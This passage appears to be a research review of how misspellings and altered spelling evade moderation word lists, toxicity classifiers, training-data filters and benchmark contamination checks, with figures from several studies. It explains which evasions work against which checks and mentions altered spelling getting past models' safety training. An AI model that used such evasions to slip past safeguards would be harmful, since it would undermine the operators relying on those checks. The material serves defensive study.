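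Much of this language may not be meant to evade anything, since people also use slang to show that they belong to a group. The toxic Weibo posts with variations drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for the other toxic posts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Weibo may show openly toxic posts to fewer people. The gap could also arise because in-group slang appears in the arguments that already attract the most replies.

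### Word lists after normalisation

Normalisation can help with the spelling part of the problem. Before the search runs, a typical program undoes symbol substitutions, removes stray punctuation inside words and collapses repeated letters. It can also look for approximate matches, so that a slightly altered word still matches the one on the list.

In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested Perspective, a Google service that scored comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity. They altered the toxic words in 24 comments, making 1,000 moderately damaged and 1,000 heavily damaged versions of each comment. The average score fell to around 0.5 or below for 18 of the 24 comments with moderate damage and for 22 with heavy damage.

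They then restored the toxic words by approximate matching and scored the comments again. The average score returned to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the moderate level and 20 at the heavy level. The largest remaining drop was 0.26.

The test favoured the defence because the list of toxic words came from the same 24 comments, and the program was built to undo the kinds of alteration that the researchers used. All the altered comments were also toxic, so the experiment could not measure how often the program would turn a harmless word into a toxic one.

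That risk extends to names and technical terms. An approximate search for "garden" also matches the surname Darden, and replacing digits with letters turns "MP3" into "mpe". An operator can limit the damage by using approximate matching only for long, distinctive words and by exempting known names and technical terms, but must then maintain a list of exemptions too.

Normalisation nearly doubled the processing time in the experiment, but it ran as a separate web service, so some of the increase may have come from making a second request. A simple substitution table inside the filter should add very little time.

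### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of tokens tend to appear in harmful text. Because it processes the whole message, it may flag an insult even when one word is illegible. But a classifier trained only on clean text may be unable to interpret the unfamiliar tokens that altered spelling produces.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* with a dataset called KOTOX. They started from 2,294 pairs of Korean sentences, one toxic and one neutral, and made three altered versions of each pair. Each version combined two to four kinds of alteration, such as respelling by sound, look-alike characters and changed spacing. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for three small classifiers.

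| Classifier | Training text | Clean test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | Clean | 76.7 | 65.9 |
| HateBERT | Altered | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | Clean | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| RoBERTa | Altered | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| XLM-R | Clean | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| XLM-R | Altered | 96.3 | 89.6 |

Half of the sentences are toxic, so random guessing would score about 50. Of the three classifiers trained on clean text, XLM-R scored highest on clean sentences but close to 50 on altered ones. It was also the most fragile, so someone choosing a filter by its clean score would have picked the one most affected by altered text. Training on altered text fixed most of the problem without lowering any classifier's clean score.

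But the same rules produced the alterations in the training and test sentences, so the classifiers were not tested on new kinds of alteration. Lee and colleagues also collected 144 altered reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. They used these to test language models trained to restore the original text, but not to test the classifiers. One trained model, Qwen2.5, scored 36.3 out of 100 for character overlap with the originals on KOTOX and 22.0 on the real reviews. Without the training, it scored 14.1 on the reviews, even when given five examples. Training on artificial alterations therefore seems to help models restore real ones, but not to substitute fully for training on real ones.

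Even after training on altered text, HateBERT misclassified 36% of sentences with added emoji and decorative symbols, compared with 27% of sentences with phonetic respellings. The sentences mix several alterations, so some count toward both rates. An operator could easily prevent some of these errors by stripping many of the symbols before running the classifier.

A classifier can also detect the disguise itself. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to mark disguised words in several European languages. The model reached an F1 score of 0.88 on artificially disguised words. Such a model doesn't identify whether the hidden word is harmful, and it might flag a dialect spelling such as "gairden", Scots for "garden". It would be more useful for selecting messages for closer review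 than for blocking them.

### Classifiers that read characters

A classifier that reads characters avoids the fixed vocabulary that makes a changed letter so disruptive. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, deployed in December 2021 for ten languages. It receives text as bytes, the units computers use to store characters. Each plain English letter takes one byte.

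At every position i, the model considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It gives each block a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average:

new x_i = p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 + p_3 x_3 + p_4 x_4

Here x_b is the list of numbers that represents the block of b bytes, and p_b is that block's weight. The model learns to score blocks during training, so it can adjust how it groups letters. It then halves the sequence's length to save computation and passes the shortened sequence through ordinary layers.

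Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with symbols or other readable substitutes. They measured the chance that each model would score a toxic comment higher than a harmless one. All the models did worse as the damage increased, but a model that reads characters beat the older Perspective model and two token-based models at every level. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, the character model reached 86.0% and mT5-small, a token-based model, reached 84.5%.

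That small remaining difference and XLM-R's 36-point gain on KOTOX suggest that training on altered text matters more than whether a classifier reads characters or tokens. The two studies used different languages and measures, so the comparison is rough.

Perspective became a standard research tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 papers that study or use it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Users are moving to language models. For example, a reply in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* recommends the AI triage feature of the forum software Discourse as a more flexible replacement.

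### Large language models as classifiers

An operator can turn a general language model into a filter by giving it the rules, a few examples and the message to check. The operator can then change the policy by editing the prompt instead of retraining a classifier. In the Twitch study, language models given only Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod on the same hateful comments, though the text of those comments was unaltered.

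Zhang and colleagues compared seven detectors on 4,308 posts that experienced players had labelled by hand. The last four in the table are language models given a prompt and five examples.

| Detector | Weibo recall | Weibo precision | Reddit recall | Reddit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58% | 37% | 39% | 25% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12% | 41% | 6% | 17% |
| COLD, a small Chinese classifier | 20% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
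| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40% | 9% | 37% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 88% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 84% | 57% | 74% |

The best language models clearly beat the general-purpose tools, but the comparison favours the language models. The models received the study's definition of toxicity and examples from the same communities, while OpenAI's service applies its own categories. On Weibo, the five examples alone raised DeepSeek-V3's recall from 62% to 80%. The researchers also chose the prompt using the same posts they reported results on.

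A bigger model was not always a better filter. GPT-4o missed 90% of the toxic posts on Reddit, while its smaller version missed 22%. GPT-4o can surely read an English insult, and its flags were usually correct, so it was probably applying a stricter standard for what counts as toxic. A filter has to understand the message and apply the platform's standard, and scale seems to help more reliably with understanding.

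DeepSeek-V3, the best detector in the study, missed 19.8% of the toxic Weibo posts. The study could not measure the error rate of Weibo's own moderation because it excluded deleted posts. DeepSeek-V3's misses often involved words replaced by others that sound alike, abbreviated swearing or cultural references. Some of these variations also get past word lists. Fillies and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with code words.

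Language models can also raise many false alarms. On 2,000 blocks of Roblox chat that Kaushik and Hasan had labelled, the open model gpt-oss-120b caught 71% of the unsafe chat (recall), but only 31% of its flags were correct (precision). The researchers also reviewed 440 cases it had confidently labelled unsafe and found that 73% were correct. That accuracy is good enough to help human reviewers but too low for blocking children's messages automatically. These figures cover all kinds of unsafe chat, most of which depends on context more than spelling.

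### Can a filter keep up with the model behind it?

A fixed keyword list protects newer models less well because it keeps missing the same share of altered messages while the models can read more of them. Suppose a filter misses 96% of messages with a certain alteration, as AutoMod did in its worst case, and the model behind it can read 90% of them. Between 86% and 90% of the messages would then both get past the filter and be readable to the model. This range is narrow even if the two rates come from separate tests, because the filter misses almost everything. Altered spelling has sometimes gotten past models' safety training too, so an operator can't rely on the model to refuse every harmful request it understands.

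A filter could use the same ability to read noisy text, but whether that is affordable depends on what the filter protects. Jigsaw's smaller character model, with 102 million parameters, handled 1,000 comments a second on one chip in load tests, with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds. At that rate, about twelve chips could check a billion messages a day if the messages arrived evenly. A large language model must read its instructions and examples along with each message. If that takes 500 tokens per message at 10 cents per million tokens, checking a billion messages costs $50,000.

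That is a serious expense for a platform like Roblox, which moderates billions of messages a day and earns little from each one. For a chatbot, every message already triggers a large model, so a filter a tenth of its size adds relatively little to the cost. Delay is also easier to manage in a chatbot, because the filter can run while the model generates its answer, and the operator can hold the answer back until the check is finished. In live chat, even the delay of about 200 milliseconds that Jigsaw's larger model has in actual service could be noticeable.

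Operators can save money by running a cheap filter on every message and sending only the doubtful ones to a large model. This works only if the cheap filter flags the messages it is likely to misclassify. A word list passes a disguised insult as harmless, so the large model would never receive it. A detector for disguised words could fill that gap, as long as it doesn't also flag every unusual name and dialect spelling.

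False alarms are the harder problem because harmful messages are usually rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 80% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 7% of the messages it flags will be harmful. More capable filters can still make the same mistakes as word lists. At least half the time, Jigsaw's character model gave a harmless sentence containing a Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without the word.

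Newer guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text, may share this weakness. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the judgements of three such models correlated with those of a word blocklist. The audit of C4 found that such lists can suppress harmless writing by minorities. The correlation could also arise because both correctly flag the same abuse, so it justifies checking for false alarms but doesn't prove that they occur. None of these studies measured false alarms on personal names, dialects or technical vocabulary. An operator would want those measurements before making a filter more tolerant of odd spellings.

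KOTOX allows a rough comparison between a small filter and a large model on similar altered text. Given five examples, GPT-4.1 restored altered neutral sentences with a character overlap of 52.6 out of 100, compared with 82.1 for native speakers. The small filter, XLM-R, could barely tell altered toxic sentences from neutral ones when trained on clean text. A small filter trained that way would have let through much text that GPT-4.1 could at least partly read.

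After training on altered text, however, the small classifiers approached or beat GPT-4.1 at detecting toxicity. They didn't need to restore the original sentences, because deciding whether a message is an insult takes less information than recovering its exact words. A small filter can therefore protect a model that is much better at reading altered text, provided the filter was trained on the right kinds of alteration.

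The small filter is weakest on alterations it has never seen. Current models can probably read more of these than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. An operator can use a current model to label recent altered messages and retrain the small filter on them, which is much cheaper than running the large model on every message. The filter would then lag behind new spellings by the time it takes to collect examples and retrain.

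## Training experiments with filtered data and altered copies

A document that slips past a word list for training data can have a more lasting effect than a message that slips past a moderation filter, because the model may learn what the document contains. The size of the effect depends on what the list removes and how much the model learns from the altered copies left behind. Researchers have tested these two factors in separate experiments.

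### A word list for a whole topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on text after removing biology that might help someone make a weapon. To build the filter's word list, they started with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms that seldom appear in general text, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers were in papers on the target topic. This left 6,178 terms.

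The list flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million. For some models, the researchers deleted every flagged document. For others, they used a small trained classifier to choose which ones to delete. The table shows how well the list alone performed on labelled test documents.

| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
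|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same documents plus web pages | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The list missed only 2% of the relevant documents in the first test but flagged about 53% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless documents were about biology, so this was a hard test of precision.

The researchers took the web pages added in the second row from those the list had already flagged, so recall on them was bound to be 100%. The paper's counts confirm this, since the list caught all 1,027 relevant web pages in the test. Nobody measured how many relevant web pages the list missed, so the second row isn't evidence that the list also works on web text.

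The same web pages give a rough estimate of the list's precision on ordinary text. Llama 3.3 classified about 75,000 flagged pages and labelled only 11% of them relevant. If that sample is typical, the list removed roughly eight harmless documents for every relevant one. Llama's labels could be wrong, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The researchers trained the classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. They set it to delete a document if any part scored above 0.0105 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, so it still heavily favoured deletion. In the final phase of language-model training, which used more scientific text, the list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier deleted about half of those.

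### What the filtered models could do

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on fairly harmless questions about the target topic, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. For the multiple-choice test below, the researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the other test, they calculated how likely the model was to produce each answer, without showing it the options together, and counted the most likely answer as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

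| Filter throughout training | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answers were scored separately, both filtered models did no better than guessing. On multiple choice they still scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because some clues remained in the options. Extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects improved a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the question format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

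Retraining on 305 million tokens of papers about the topic also restored the knowledge much less readily in models trained on filtered data than in models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. But the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so filtering the training data offers little protection when a model can look the material up.

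The filtered models were less able to use a supplied passage when a separate method disrupted their internal processing of the topic. All of the defences failed when the researchers combined retraining with a supplied passage.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined two smaller models from another team, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance. The researchers suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, while a general tendency can come from many kinds of text. If so, a filter could remove every openly harmful document without removing the tendency.

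### Why the recall figure may not hold for noisy text

The test documents were clean text from a database of scientific papers, and three-quarters of the relevant ones were rewrites by a smaller Llama model as lectures, exams or articles. The rewrites vary the style, but a language model normally spells technical terms correctly. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about results on scanned papers, careless forum posts or deliberate misspellings.

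The drop in recall would depend on how many listed terms a document contains. Suppose that every term has 15 characters and appears once, and that noise alters characters independently. The table gives the chance that at least two terms survive, which is enough for the list to still flag the document.

| Listed terms in the document | 1% of characters altered | 5% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
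| 2 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 76% | 27% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |

A badly scanned paper full of technical terms would nearly always be caught, while a short post with two terms could easily get through. Average recall on long papers doesn't show this difference. As with keyword filters, deliberate alteration would do more harm than random noise.

The classifier can't catch these documents, because it only reviews what the list has flagged. The list saved computation by clearing more than 90% of documents without further checks. The same problem arises in a moderation system when the first stage, which uses little computation, passes a disguised insult as harmless.

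Running the classifier on every document would take little computation compared with training, though. The whole filtering process used at most 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and covering every document would raise this to roughly 3%, assuming that flagged and unflagged documents are about equally long. The share falls as models grow, to about 0.3% for a model with ten times as many parameters and the same amount of data. The classifier would also need some noisy training examples, since small classifiers trained on clean Korean text did badly on altered sentences.

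Some indirect evidence suggests that these models learned little from noisy documents that the filter missed. The training data was mostly web text, which presumably included some misspelled documents on the topic, and the filtered models still scored at chance when answers were scored separately. However, the builders of the web collection had already selected for quality, which probably removed many of the worst scans. All the models were also the same size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the same documents.

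### Whose text a list removes

Low precision did little measurable harm to general ability in *Deep Ignorance*. The average score fell by half a point with the list alone and rose slightly with the classifier. But that average covers just four tests, on school and professional subjects, everyday physics, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing sensible continuations. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

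Such tests can miss some effects of filtering, such as those of the C4 word list. The list targets obscene and offensive words, and C4 excluded any page that contained one. Dodge and colleagues documented in 2021 that this filter was biased against writing by and about minorities. A model trained on the remaining pages could do well at everyday physics and still know less about those groups or read their dialects less well.

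Both lists remove harmless text, but the losses affect different people. A biology list mostly deletes harmless biology, which a developer can partly replace with other scientific text, as O'Brien and colleagues did in one of their setups. A list of offensive words can delete a community's writing about itself. Before extending a list to catch misspellings, a developer should therefore check how many documents it removes and whose they are.

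### How altered copies add up in memory

Training data contains many copies of the same passages. Developers remove duplicates to save computation and to reduce memorisation, which is a model's retention of the exact wording of its training text. Even removing only exact repeats works quite well. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from prompts, cites a 2022 experiment in which deleting repeated passages from training data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

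Exact matching misses fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some words or tokens changed. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much these contribute to memorisation. They used Llama 2 7B to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and assigned about half at random to the training data. They inserted each chosen passage into a public-domain book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens replaced. They varied the replaced positions from copy to copy and filled them with plausible tokens predicted by another language model. They then further trained an existing model, usually GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, for one round on 100 such books.

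To test memorization, the researchers measured how well the trained model predicted each original passage, compared with Llama 2 7B. A passage that the model predicts unusually well was probably in its training data. The AUC is the chance that a passage from the training data scores higher on this measure than one that was left out. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the model and the training settings. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the training with one to ten exact copies, and found the number of exact copies, ν, that gave the same AUC as the altered set. The weight of one altered copy is then:

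ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

Subtracting 1 from the numerator and denominator excludes the unchanged copy that was always present. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the set was equivalent to 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy had a weight of 5.36/9, or about 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last column gives the calculated probability that a copy with randomly placed changes still shares 50 consecutive tokens with the original, a common threshold for removing duplicates.

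| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | Weight of one altered copy | Shares a 50-token run with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 | under 0.1% |

A copy with five tokens replaced usually escapes exact deduplication but still contributes more than three-quarters as much to memorisation as an exact copy. This contribution shrinks gradually as more tokens are changed.

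The result was similar for four models from different developers. With ten tokens replaced, the weight was between 0.60 and 0.65, and with 50 replaced it was between 0.13 and 0.19.

Inserting tokens did less harm than replacing them. The weight was 0.83 with one random token inserted after every 20 tokens, and 0.70 with ten. With a random token between every two original ones, it was still 0.21. Changing the order mattered more, and the weight fell to roughly 0.53 when about a tenth of the token pairs were in the wrong order.

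### Wording and meaning

The models mainly memorized tokens, not meaning. Copies with ten tokens replaced at random, which often makes nonsense of a sentence, still had a weight of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for plausible replacements. Complete paraphrases, which keep the meaning, had weights of only 0.13 to 0.34, depending on which model wrote them. The paraphrases with higher weights also shared more four-token runs with the original, so much of their effect probably came from wording they had in common with it.

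*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Imperial College London's summary for the public, says that reworded and lightly modified text both contribute nearly as much as exact copies. The figures for paraphrases don't support this for reworded text.

None of these tests used misspellings, but the earlier results on tokens allow a rough estimate of their effect. Tao and colleagues found that changing one character alters about three tokens. At that rate, four typos in a 100-token passage would alter about a dozen tokens, which suggests a weight between 0.5 and 0.65. A passage written entirely in leetspeak would share few tokens with the original, so it should add little to the model's memory of the normal spelling.

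But remembering wording is different from learning a fact. A model that can read leetspeak might learn from such a passage that the library closes at noon without getting better at reciting the original sentence, and the AUC would hardly change. The low weights for paraphrases therefore don't show that a model learns little from reworded text, or how much semantic duplicates of test questions can raise a score.

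### Does scale change the weight?

Larger models memorised much more from the same data. With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.61 for the GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters and close to 1 for the one with 2.7 billion. But the weight of an altered copy was about the same at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and slightly higher at 125 million.

Shilov and colleagues also gave the models the first half of a passage and scored how closely the continuation matched the true text, with 1 being a perfect match.

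| Copies in the training data | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One exact copy and nine with ten tokens replaced | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.18 | 0.31 |

In both models, altered copies produced somewhat under half the gain that exact copies did, but the gain from exact copies was about twice as large in the bigger model. A larger model therefore memorizes more from the altered copies that deduplication misses, mainly because it memorizes more overall. The results varied widely between passages, and even with ten exact copies, the models reproduced the full continuation for only four or five passages in 100.

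This is modest evidence about the effect of scale. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers added the passages in a short round of further training instead of mixing them into the original training data.

### How common altered copies are

Fuzzy duplicates, or near copies, are common among passages that already repeat a lot. *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper by the same team (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), searched the roughly 80% of the Pile that was still available. The team sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times. Almost 15% had at least one near copy with a single token replaced, and almost 30% had one with up to four replaced. For a tenth of the passages, these near copies outnumbered the exact ones. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only near copies that were themselves repeated.

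The 2026 paper studied SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose builders had already removed near-identical documents. The researchers chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each passage had another 4,000 near copies within 14 edits (single-token insertions, deletions or replacements) and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. These are estimates from a scan of 5% of the collection.

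Ordinary sentences probably have far fewer near copies. The repeated passages include software licences and template-based Wikipedia articles about French towns. Such text is rarely secret or dangerous, though the same mechanism would apply to a private letter or a test question that circulated in many slightly different versions.

Deleting shared runs of 50 tokens would remove many near copies, especially those with few edits, because real edits tend to cluster and leave long runs unchanged. But an average of 2,500 near copies per passage would remain within 20 edits of the original, each with a weight of more than 0.3 exact copies. Together they would have the same effect as at least 750 exact copies, if weights measured with ten copies also hold for thousands.

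Shorter runs would catch more but also delete more useful text. Searching directly for near copies is slow. Scanning only a twentieth of SlimPajama for copies of a few hundred passages took 96 hours on 80 processors. A developer could reasonably use exact deduplication on the whole collection and tolerant matching only for the material that matters most, such as personal records or test questions.

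### Many documents or one

A few misspelled documents probably matter little when a model needs many documents to learn a topic. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning even when trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of clean, relevant text. A few garbled pages that got past the keyword list would contain far fewer tokens. For this kind of knowledge, a filter that misses 2% of documents, or even 10%, can still be mostly effective.

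When a single page contains the solutions to a test, a list that catches 98% of relevant pages is no help if that page is among the 2% it misses. Altered copies of the page make the problem worse because they reinforce one another. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a single exact copy gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding nine copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced raised it to 0.92.

A model doesn't need to have memorised an answer if it can find a page containing it during the test. The filtered biology models could answer from a passage in the prompt, and a model that reads noisy text well could do the same with a misspelled passage.

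No experiment has directly tested whether larger models learn more facts from documents that a keyword filter misses because of misspellings. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge at only one model size, and the memorisation experiments tested recall of wording in small models. Researchers could investigate the question by filtering a harmless topic out of the training data, putting back a known number of documents with the listed terms misspelled, and training models of several sizes on the result.

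## Audits of contamination checks

Training on a single page of test answers can raise a model's score, so developers search their training data for test questions. Nearly all published searches compare strings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine model releases from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that every method the developers named was lexical. Google mentioned a check on meaning in its Gemini 2.5 report but did not explain it.

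### The published rules

To remove test material from GPT-3's training data, OpenAI searched for any run of 13 words that a training document shared with a test, ignoring punctuation and capitals. It cut out each shared run and a 200-character window around it, and deleted the whole document if that left more than ten pieces. It ignored runs that matched more than ten documents, since most of those were legal boilerplate or common phrases. A bug left some overlaps in the training data, and OpenAI didn't retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

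For GPT-4, OpenAI switched to matching characters. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each test question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. It then recalculated the scores without the contaminated questions. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that the check can miss a contaminated question if the copy in the training data differs slightly.

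*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool that takes runs of tokens at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up in an index of test questions. A hit triggers a closer comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues list the run length as 13 tokens, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the default as 5. The K2-Horizon developers used the same tool but raised the length to 8, and their version gives rare runs more weight and requires short questions to match more closely.

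Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes two overlap rules and a search for canary strings. Anthropic removed any document containing at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer test items, it removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token runs overlapped with a test.

### One question through the checks

Here is an invented test question in three versions. The answer is 30.

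| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | A librarian has 48 garden books and puts the same number on each of 6 shelves. She then lends out 3 books from every shelf. How many garden books are left? |
| Misspelled | A librarian has 48 garden books and puts the same nubmer on each of 6 shelves. She then lends out 3 books form every shelf. How many garden books are left? |
| Reworded | A library divides forty-eight books about gardening evenly between six shelves. If readers borrow three from each shelf, what total remains? |

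The table shows what each rule would do with a web page that contains only one version and its answer, if each word counts as one token.

| Rule | Clean | Misspelled | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 13 words | caught | missed | missed |
| GPT-4: 50 characters | caught | missed | missed |
| Olmo 3, if runs have 13 tokens | caught | missed | missed |
| Olmo 3, if runs have 5 tokens | caught | depends on the closer comparison | missed |
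| Claude Opus 4.5: five question-and-answer pairs | missed | missed | missed |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 40% of 20-token runs | caught | missed | missed |

The misspelled version has only two wrong words out of 31, but its longest intact run is 11 words. Of its 27 five-word runs, 17 are intact. With spaces removed, its longest intact stretch is 42 characters, so GPT-4's rule misses it for any choice of three strings. The five-pair rule is meant for pages that copy a large part of a multiple-choice test, so it misses even the clean version, which contains only one question.

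A check that looks for shorter runs can easily catch misspellings this light. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule that looks for shared runs of eight tokens and flags a question if more than half of its tokens match. In the misspelled version, 29 of the 31 words belong to an intact run of at least eight, so this rule would flag it. The model's developers then searched by meaning, which could catch the reworded version too. Some methods in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) instead allow a few tokens within a run to differ.

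Normalisation can also make a check more fragile. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removed common words such as "the" and "from" before looking for runs of 13 words. That leaves about 17 words of the library question, and every run of 13 includes "number", so one typo in that word hides the whole question from the check. Mistyping "from" as "form" also adds a word to the filtered text, because "form" isn't on a list of common words.

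Developers still use exact matching for new models. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which presents a model that writes mathematical proofs, describes a check on problems written in ordinary language that requires the complete statement to match after normalisation. A person reviews approximate matches, which prevents false removals but is feasible only when there are few such matches.

### False matches

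Looser matching rules flag more text that isn't contaminated. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words that had symbols inserted between their letters. OpenAI's overlap check ignored symbols, so it matched these puzzles to text that did not contain them. It flagged 86% of the 10,000 puzzles, but GPT-3 solved about the same share of the flagged puzzles (66.8%) as of the others (67.1%).

The scrambled-word puzzles produced a more misleading signal of memorisation. When only the first and last letters were kept in place, GPT-3 solved 49.8% of the flagged puzzles and 13.8% of the rest, because the flagged puzzles were easier. OpenAI found that most of them were trivial, such as "kayak", which was the same before and after scrambling.

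Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because unrelated questions can share a long list of options such as "True, True" and "False, False". Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a check that combines matches of 13-word and 7-word runs and is meant to exempt stock phrases like these. On reading tests, GPT-3's check flagged over 90% of the questions in three collections. In every overlap OpenAI inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer.

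Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, searched much larger collections and found a low rate of false matches. They made 46 terabytes of text searchable with a compressed index called an FM-index. A program builds the index by sorting every position in the text by what follows it and storing the character that comes before each position. Sorting puts similar contexts together, so the stored characters compress well, and the index takes up 44% as much space as the text. A search starts with the last character of a phrase and works backwards, narrowing the range of possible positions at each step. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the size of the collection.

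For each test item, they took a 50-character string starting at every word and calculated:

η = (strings found in the collection) / (all strings from the item)

They called an item clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. In DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text, 27.7% of the sampled items from the knowledge test MMLU were dirty, as were 32.6% of those from the science test ARC-Challenge. A language model reviewed the dirty items in this collection and judged 82.6% to be exact copies with the correct answer and 1% to be false matches.

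Those rates are probably too low, because the search is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches. If a web page contained the misspelled library question, only 3 of the 22 strings from the clean version would match, giving an η of 14%. The item would therefore count as clean. Xu and colleagues warn that their search may miss copies with minor differences.

### Training on reworded questions

A missed copy matters only if the model learns something from it. Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model reword each test question until an overlap check no longer detected it, then trained models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

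| Test | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |

The MMLU scores come from training on versions in which only the question was reworded. When the answer options were reworded too, the smaller model scored 82.0 and the larger one 85.9. Even training on Chinese translations of the questions, with the options left in English, gave 91.1 and 93.7. The larger model always scored higher, but its score rose more than the smaller model's only on HumanEval.

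This was a worst case, because the models went through the reworded MMLU questions 16 times with nothing else mixed in. A real training run might include a few copies among trillions of tokens. The experiment can't show how often overlap checks miss reworded questions, because the researchers kept only versions that the check missed. But it does show that a model can learn the answers to a test from text that shares no long run of words with the test.

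Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step check called an LLM decontaminator. It compares embeddings to find the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then asks a strong model such as GPT-4 whether any of them is a reworded copy. Embeddings alone are hard to use because questions on the same subject can be close in meaning without being copies. The second step deals with this using only a few judgements per test question, however large the training data is. Using this check, they found that two popular collections of training text overlapped with 8–18% of HumanEval's problems.

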